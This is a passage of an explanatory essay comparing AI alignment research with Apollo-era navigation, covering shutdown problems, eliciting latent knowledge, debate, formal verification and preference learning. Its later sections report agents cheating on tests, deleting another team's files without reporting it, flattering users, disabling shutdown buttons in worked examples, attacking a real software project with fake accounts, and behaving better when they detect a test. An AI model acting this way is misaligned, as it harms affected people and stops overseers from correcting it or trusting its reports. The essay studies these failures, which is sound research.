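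MIRI expects such ideas to spread only after someone has made them precise. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed it into a few equations that others could use. MIRI said its work was at best comparable to Faraday's notes. One of its results is logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down such a method. It wasn't useful to AI engineers, and MIRI didn't expect it to be. This makes MIRI's progress hard for outsiders to judge, and MIRI conceded that its case rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

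### Aiming for the Moon without Newton

In October 2018, a month before the update, MIRI published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world with aircraft but without Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, worries that a rocket aimed at the Moon won't arrive there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and adjust on the way.

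Beth's institute is studying the simpler question of how to fire a cannonball on a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it circles forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but answers that anyone who could plot a path to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

With Newton's laws, the answer takes one line. Gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration of a circular path, so if $R$ is the Earth's radius and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity at its surface,

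$$\frac{v^2}{R} = g, \qquad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx 7.9 \text{ km/s}.$$

Newton published those laws in 1687, 273 years before Kalman's paper. Beth could not have used a Kalman filter, because it needs the laws of motion to make its predictions. If alignment is in Beth's position, the twenty months from Kalman's paper in March 1960 to the Ames report in November 1961 are the wrong comparison, because they cover only the last step.

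*An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the starting point back to 1400, when people would first have had to invent systematic science. It concludes that which work is right depends on how much is missing and that both theory and engineering with today's neural networks are reasonable bets.

Alfonso's plan to steer on the way is better than it sounds, because Apollo did this. But a crew could steer only because they could estimate how far off course they were and calculate which engine firing would correct the error. Beth also suspects that steering fins stop working high up, so a pilot could correct a small error there but not a large one.

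The equivalent plan for AI is to pause training periodically, test the system, and correct it before it becomes too capable to control. This works if developers can detect misalignment from the tests and know which change would correct it.

Yudkowsky's dialogue illustrates what lacking the basic concepts would be like, but it gives no evidence that alignment lacks them. Showing that would require an actual question about agents that the existing concepts can't handle.

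### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes several such questions using two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change.

Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, and so does state-space control. If a spacecraft's engine fires between steps, its state changes according to

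$$x_n = \Phi x_{n-1} + B u_{n-1},$$

where $u$ is the firing. The computer that chooses $u$ is not part of the state $x$. An engineer can therefore put any $u$ into the equation and read off the result, even for a firing the computer would never choose. To find the best action, the computer compares the results of the alternatives.

But Emmy's decision is a product of the world she is modeling. If she understands herself well enough, she can work out what she will do, and her model gives every other action a probability of zero. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an action divides by the probability of the action, so for an action she is certain not to take, it gives $0/0$, which is undefined.

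The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can fail. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program and the rules of its small world. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though there seems to be no such proof to find.

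This is because, in ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. That makes $S$ true. The first half is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own program.
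4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes the $5.

Each step is logically correct, so more thinking doesn't help. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it less, and the proof works only because the agent takes the $5.

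Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions avoids the division by zero but can give it absurd expectations. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, which pays $5, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The right path pays $10, but a damaged agent collects the money only one time in ten. The agent calculates that going right is worth $1, so it keeps going left.

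Having the agent occasionally act at random works better, because it learns what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, so the agent would learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

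Anyone reading the problem can see that the right choice is to take the $10 rather than the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes such a problem down has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. Engineers could separate a spacecraft's computer from its surroundings because the Moon's gravity doesn't depend on what the computer is calculating.

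Emmy is also smaller than her world, so the possibilities she considers can't include a complete description of it. Many guarantees about learning assume that they do. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, when it is fair. Each head triples the odds in favor of the second theory, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the odds favor one of the two false theories by about 59,000 to 1. With more tosses, the odds swing back and forth between the two theories forever. A diverging Kalman filter is likewise overconfident because the truth lies outside its model.

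Demski and Garrabrant don't expect a real AI system to take the $5. They think failures in such simple cases show that researchers are working with the wrong basic concepts, which developers shouldn't have to rely on when they build powerful systems.

### The seven items again

By November 1961, NASA and the Ames engineers had completed all seven parts of the lunar problem's specification. Most of those parts are missing or incomplete for an advanced AI system that is part of the world it acts in.

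| Item | Flight around the Moon | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | Six numbers | Its goals and beliefs, which have no agreed mathematical definition |
| Laws of change | Gravity | Exact rules of computation, but no theory of which goals training produces |
| Dependence of measurements on the unknowns | Geometry | No known formula that connects behavior with goals |
| Error statistics | Random, independent errors | Unknown, and the system might choose when to fail |
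| Criterion | Smallest expected squared error | What people want, which nobody can write as a formula |
| Resource limits | Weight, optics, a small computer | Computing power and time, which developers know |
| Test of success | Distance from the planned points | Good behavior in tests, which may not continue afterward |

The third item poses a problem familiar to control engineers. Suppose one system has the intended goal, and another has a different goal but behaves well in tests so that its makers will keep it. Both produce the same test results, so the goal isn't observable from that behavior, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by looking inside them, if they knew what a goal looks like there.

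Demski and Garrabrant also give an exact limit on testing. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. An observer who can't read the code must wait that long to be certain that a program of the same length is safe. As programs get longer, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The limit applies only to certainty from testing alone, so it doesn't rule out reading the code or accepting some risk.

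The missing criterion matters because training needs a measurable target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this target is usually only a proxy for what the developers want, and that strong optimization can turn the difference into serious failures. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, whichever alignment method its developers use. The proof rests on five assumptions, one of which is that nobody can evaluate everything.

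The squared error that the Kalman filter minimized was also a proxy, since the mission needed to save propellant. The proxy did no harm because nothing on the spacecraft was searching for a way to achieve low squared error without navigating well.

The table describes the most ambitious version of the whole alignment problem. Some narrower problems, such as getting a system to accept being shut down, do have precise statements.

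### Is there a precise theory to find?

Alignment's central problem might never be stated precisely. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings. Agent foundations rests on the assumption that intelligence is like momentum, an attitude Ngo called realism about rationality. He thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks both work despite being messy. If so, a neat theory of ideal agents might not describe any system that people will build.

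Even fitness obeys exact laws at the population level, however. If one strain of bacteria leaves 10% more descendants per generation than another, the ratio between their numbers grows by 10% per generation, whatever the cause of the advantage. So a theory of agents could be precise about some things even if nobody can calculate a system's goals from its parts. Most MIRI researchers, though, did not expect a solution to alignment to be anywhere near as compact as Maxwell's equations.

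*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* answers the doubt with history. People once thought nature was too complicated to predict, and scientists made their first progress on unusually simple systems, such as the planets. For the same approach to work on agents, researchers would need to find some that are simple enough to analyze but still have the difficulties that matter in real ones.

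Ngo has since become more optimistic about general principles. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free" and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment.

If Ngo's earlier view was right, refineries are a better precedent than Apollo. Refinery engineers learned to control their plants without accurate equations, but this took years of industrial practice, and they could test their controllers on the real plant.

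### Can engineering come first?

Even if a precise theory exists, engineers may not have to wait for it. Human minds evolved before anyone understood them, and NASA flew nonlinear filters for decades without a complete theory of when they work.

John Wentworth takes up this objection in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). The essay starts with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded it for weight. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, the rule that a proxy stops being a good measure when people optimize for it. Wentworth admits that markets and reputations solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Similarly, the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key used only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it.

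Wentworth replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results. With a powerful AI system, they might not notice a mistake in time. If people train a system on their judgments of what is good, it learns to produce results that look good to them, even when those judgments are wrong.

Wentworth therefore wants what the essay calls True Names, definitions that hold up even when something is trying hard to exploit them. The example is a device that leaks a radio signal, which its designers have made uncorrelated with the secret inside. Suppose the secret $s$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is $r = s^2$. The average of $s$ is zero, and so is the covariance:

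$$E[s\,r] = E[s^3] = \frac{-1 + 0 + 1}{3} = 0.$$

A Kalman filter uses only covariances, so it would give this signal a gain of zero. But an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly. A better measure is the mutual information,

$$I = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)},$$

which is 0.92 bits here, out of the 1.58 bits in the secret. If the designers reduce it to zero, nobody can learn anything about the secret from the signal, however clever they are.

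Mutual information is proof that some intuitive ideas have definitions this strong, but it is much weaker evidence that human values have one. Wentworth allows that a definition of something else, such as willingness to accept correction, might work instead.

How much engineers need such definitions depends mainly on how much warning they will get of failures. Apollo 8's bad onboard estimate was obvious with plenty of time left to correct it. If AI systems fail as visibly and as early, engineers can repair them without a full theory, so Wentworth's argument is strongest for failures that engineers would mistake for success.

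### The field in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in agent foundations still disagree about what kind of subject it is. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair writes that they are trying to understand a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, and are still working out which mathematical objects to use. Altair sees no use for experiments, because powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and current AI models don't show the phenomenon. Altair cites Alan Turing as a precedent, because he worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments.

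An anonymous commenter on the essay objected that humans and current AI models are already partly agents, and that there is little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it doesn't apply to either. The critic also suspected that computation is a rare case of an idea that turned out to have a neat mathematical form, and that people remember it for that reason. Another commenter replied that information theory and many of Galileo's concepts also began with pure thought, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that such ideas lasted because scientists later checked them against experiments.

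The history of the Kalman filter gives each side some support. Kalman derived the filter mathematically, but the Ames engineers could soon test it because they knew how to simulate a flight. Agent foundations has no comparable test yet.

It does have theorems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable world and gives simpler ones more weight. Like Alexei, AIXI stands outside its world. The most obvious way to put it inside is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had analyzed it in detail.

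Wyeth and Hutter showed that the agent can fail to learn even a very simple world, in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it learns any world without randomness. They don't know whether this extends to random worlds, or whether the agent would ever choose the actions that prevent it from learning the rule.

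Wyeth and Hutter also review an approach that MIRI researchers developed with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, so the true world can be among those it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent but say it has one serious limitation, which is that the agent has unlimited computing power. The theory fills in some of the blank items by ignoring resource limits, which are what made the lunar problem hard for the older methods.

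The field is still small enough that individual groups and projects matter. The research group Dovetail is seeking a mathematical understanding of AI agents, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. Ngo mentored the project behind *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which studies agents in conflict with their future selves and used substantial AI help for its mathematics. Such help can speed up proofs, so choosing definitions becomes a larger share of the work. MIRI expected that to be slow, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been.

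Even people who believe in the research see time as a problem. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would usually do more good by working to slow AI down, but its author continues with theory because their strengths lie there.

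## Alignment problems that do have a precise statement

Researchers have stated several narrower alignment problems precisely enough to prove theorems about them, although nobody can yet state the central problem as precisely as NASA's engineers stated lunar navigation. Learning from human preferences, the most widely used alignment method so far, also started from a clear statement, and developers put it into products within about five years. In each case, though, at least one of the seven parts of a problem specification is missing or only approximate.

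### Shutting down on request

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an AI system with a shutdown button and listed what its makers would want from it. The system should do its normal work well until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause them to press it. Any new system it builds should obey the button too.

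These conditions conflict because a system usually gets more done if it stays on. Suppose running is worth 10 to the system, being off is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average and disabling it is worth 10, so the system would give up to 2 to disable it.

One repair is to compensate the system for the press. If $U_N$ is the value of normal work and $U_S$ the value of shutting down, the system receives $U_N$ without a press and $U_S + \theta$ after one, where

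$$\theta = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}].$$

In the example $\theta$ is 10. The system now expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If cutting the button's wire saves electricity worth 0.1, the system expects 10.1 from cutting it, so it does. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions and called the problem "wide-open".

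The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that the difficulty affects a large class of agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the proof, in which an agent can press the button, leave it alone, or stop anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it plans by reasoning backward from the end, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these and a few similar assumptions, an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will cause it to be pressed if it expects to do better switched off.

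An agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Such an agent is hard to design if it ranks every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal. If it is indifferent between earning \$5 before a shutdown and earning \$5 without one, it must prefer \$6 without a shutdown to \$5 before one, and it will disable the button to get the \$6.

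Thornley proposes letting the agent have gaps in its preferences. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't after one of the salaries rises by \$100, although the raise would decide it if they had valued the careers exactly equally. An agent could similarly lack a preference between early and late shutdown, yet still prefer more work to less in either case. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly like this.

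*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences by a different argument. It treats shutdown as a game in which the system tries to satisfy a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. A non-Archimedean utility is one in which no amount of one good outweighs another. Ordinary numbers don't allow this, because if obeying the shutdown button is worth 1,000 and each unit of work is worth 1, then 1,001 units of work outweigh obedience.

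*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds such an ordering into a design. The system has separate learned scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting its impact, all of which take priority over the task. If each learned score has a mean-squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the planning is at most $\varepsilon$ short of optimal, the theorem bounds the probability that the system violates any of these conditions. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small in the situations the system will meet, and nobody can measure that in advance.

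Even a system that wants what its operator wants can have a reason to bypass the operator if it has private information. Suppose opening a valve is worth 10 to both, but the operator's gauge is broken and shows danger half the time, and the system cannot tell the operator about the fault. If the system asks for permission, the operator refuses half the time, so asking is worth 5 on average, and the system opens the valve without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes incentives of this kind. It also cautions that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything the operator cares about, so a system that avoids shutdown to maximize them can still be a concern.

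All these theorems take an agent's preferences as given, but no theory predicts which preferences training will produce. Alignment therefore lacks an equivalent of the laws of change in the lunar specification.

### Asking a model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a problem that looks much like state estimation. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted pictures look good. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted picture would still look good, but to predict it, the network may have to represent the photograph. The problem is to train the network to report that the photograph is there.

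A Kalman filter relies on a known equation, $z = Hx + v$, that relates the measurements $z$ to the hidden state $x$ and the noise $v$. In the diamond problem, the hidden state is whatever the network represents about the diamond. Researchers can read every number inside the network without noise, whereas measurements of a spacecraft are always noisy. But researchers have no equivalent of $H$, so they don't know which numbers represent the diamond.

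They could try to learn the connection by training a reporter, a program that reads the network's internal numbers and answers questions. They would train it on cases where they know the answers. The resulting reporter might translate what the network represents into plain language, or it might work out what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers to every question that people can answer correctly, so this training can't distinguish between them. They differ only when someone has fooled the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same argument to chatbots, where training can't distinguish telling the truth from saying what the questioner believes.

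Favoring the simpler reporter may not help. According to ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If the two models are very different, translating between them could be more complicated than imitating a person who watches a camera.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out \$274,000, including 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000. None met ARC's standard of solving the problem in the worst case.

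ARC then tried to formalize how people explain things without proving them. It starts from the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If the camera shows a diamond and a scale under it registers the right weight, the usual explanation for their agreement is that the diamond is there. A system that could tell when they agree for some other reason could raise an alarm.

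This work led to a conjecture that needs no stories about diamonds. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC considers circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits, with a different output for every input. The property of interest is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and for a random circuit each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of breaking the property, so the expected number that break it is

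$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n.$$

For $n = 10$ that is 1,024, and the chance that none of them does is about $10^{-445}$. A circuit with the property almost certainly has it for a reason, and ARC conjectures that this reason always has a short description. More exactly, there should be a fast program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. It should accept every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, and reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

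The conjecture is mathematically precise, but it remains unclear how much a proof would reveal about trained networks, which are not random circuits, and whether it would supply the missing $H$.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a person judges. The hope is that the judge can pick the right answer even when the question is too hard to answer alone.

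A judge might need to check the claim that White can force a win from a certain chess position within ten moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion lines of play, too many for the judge to check. In a debate, one system plays White's best moves and the other looks for the best replies, so the judge only has to look at the final position of one line. If the claim is false, a good opponent will find a reply that refutes it.

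Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A judge with limited time who checks a single system's argument can settle the questions in NP, the class of questions with a short, easily checked proof. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

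Ideal debaters would need enormous computing power. Without it, an honest debater can know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. For example, a dishonest opponent can split a false claim into 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. If the judge checks one step at random, there is a 99% chance that it will be fine. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that arguments like this had already appeared in experiments with people.

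In that paper's protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover must then choose one of these claims and argue that its estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know which step is false, so it can't show that any estimate is too low. Together, the estimates leave the main claim in serious doubt, so the dishonest argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

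The protocol can fail on long arguments that are correct. If an argument has 1,000 true steps and the estimator gives each one 99.9%, the prover can hardly show that this is too low. Yet multiplying the estimates as if the steps were independent gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. The protocol therefore works as intended only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Without stability, the protocol is less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. It is not known how many important arguments are stable.

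*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth while disclosing information they shouldn't. For example, if a debater chooses between two equally good wordings 100 times, those choices can carry 100 bits of information to anyone who knows the code.

The main gap is in the statistics of the judge's errors. The theorems assume a judge who gets each small step right, or at least errs predictably. But people make systematic mistakes, and training rewards the debater that learns to exploit them.

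### A proof that a system is safe

The most ambitious of these proposals would require AI developers to prove that a system is safe before they use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

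A small example has all three. Suppose a controlled temperature deviates from its target by $x$ degrees, and the world model is

$$x_{n+1} = 0.5\,x_n + w_n, \qquad |w_n| \le 1,$$

where $w_n$ is any disturbance within the limit. The specification is that the deviation must never exceed 10 degrees. If it is at most 10 now, then at the next step it is at most $0.5 \times 10 + 1 = 6$. The same argument applies at every later step, so one line of arithmetic covers all possible futures, which no number of tests could do.

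If the real disturbances can reach 6 degrees, the deviation can reach 11. The proof is still valid, but only for a system with smaller disturbances. An engineer can guard against this by overstating the disturbances, as with a Kalman filter, but this makes the design more cautious.

Andrew Dickson's main argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. To prove that an AI system won't help someone make a dangerous virus, one would need a model of how any DNA sequence affects the human body. Nobody has such a model, or the measurements of real people and places it would require. Dickson therefore doubts that strong guarantees about the physical world are coming soon.

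Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write and check the models, and they don't require every model to be complete. Their approach looks most promising for narrow systems with known physics, which is where engineers already use it. For a general assistant, both the laws of change and the criterion are missing, and someone would have to define harm for every situation the assistant might face.

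### The method that spread

Learning from human preferences avoids having to define what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, gives each clip a score $r$ and learns to predict the choices from

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

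A clip that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. The robot then practices to raise its score. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach it a backflip.

The paper appeared in June 2017. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying developers in January 2022, four years and seven months later. ChatGPT followed that November, five years and five months after the paper. By comparison, the uptake lag from Kalman's paper in March 1960 to Apollo 8 in December 1968 was eight years and nine months.

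OpenAI had some of the advantages that Ames had in 1960. The formula for comparisons dated from 1952, and some of the people who developed the method worked at OpenAI, so the company didn't need a chance visit to learn about it. A bad answer from a chatbot was also much less dangerous than a bad estimate on the way to the Moon, so OpenAI could release the product and fix it later.

But the criterion was people's approval, which was a stand-in for what they want. In one of the early experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

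Even a slight bias in people's judgments can have a large effect. Suppose that they prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time. The reward model then gives flattery a lead of 0.2 points. Developers usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the original one, in which case the best it can do is to give each answer $y$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

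where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^4$, or about 55. A model that flattered in half of its answers before training would do so in 98% of them afterward.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Flattery has persisted since then, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, reports a 17% sycophancy rate for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026.

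Developers also train models on automatic tests for programming and other work that a computer can check, using a passed test as a stand-in for doing the job. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and reported nothing. Across 25 scenarios, the shares of runs with cheating were as follows.

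| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). Still, Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, so developers can apparently reduce cheating a lot without a new theory.

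The rate also depends on what agents believe the criterion is and what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

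Only one alignment method went from theory to use quickly, partly because it used an approximate criterion. Like Doyle's controller, a model can be close to optimal for its criterion and still fail on something its designers left out.

### Models that notice the test

A low cheating rate on a test is reassuring only if models behave the same way outside the test. Unlike a spacecraft, whose path is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model can detect signs of a test and change its behavior in response.

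The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered this in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no harm.

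In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that nothing was real may therefore not explain the attacks. The researchers advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

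Test awareness can also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took an environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

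Suppose the two rates for Fable 5.2 hold generally. If $a$ is the share of tests that the model recognizes, $p_T$ its cheating rate when it recognizes a test and $p_D$ its rate otherwise, the measured rate is

$$m = a\,p_T + (1-a)\,p_D.$$

If the model recognizes nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate $m$ of $0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 34\%$, or about 10%, while the rate in ordinary use will be 34%. Testers who know only $m$ have one equation with three unknowns: the share of tests the model recognizes, its rate when it recognizes a test, and its rate when it doesn't. To find these, they have to vary what the model believes about its situation, as peralice did.

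Developers have begun to measure part of this. Anthropic's audits found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company published little about how the behavior changed, or whether it got better or worse. The same uncertainty affects the Mythos 5 incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replications, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop.

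AI developers can build realistic tests, but every sign that a model is being tested adds an error of unknown size to the result. More capable models will probably detect more of these signs.

### When AI solves stated problems in days

AI has become extremely good at problems with a complete statement. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition gives three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ steps. For more than two decades, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some fixed $c > 0$, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

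The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October 2026, with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic published the paper eleven days later, with a version of the proof that the program Lean can check. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

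If alignment researchers could state their problems this completely, the problems might go from statement to solution in days instead of years. There seems to be no published case yet of an AI system settling an open conjecture from alignment research. Few such conjectures are fully formal. ARC's conjecture about circuits is one of them, and it apparently remains open.

The 3-SAT result also shows what can happen when a problem statement omits something. The hypothesis concerned only how the number of steps grows as $n$ becomes very large, and it set no limit on how large $n$ must be before a faster method helps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could hold such a problem, so the algorithm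 is useless in practice, even though it settles the theoretical question. An AI system could likewise give a quick and correct but useless answer to a badly chosen question about alignment.

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it states the right result, with a somewhat weaker bound. This check was manageable because 3-SAT has had an exact definition for decades. A formal claim that an AI system is safe would have to be checked against an idea that has no agreed definition.

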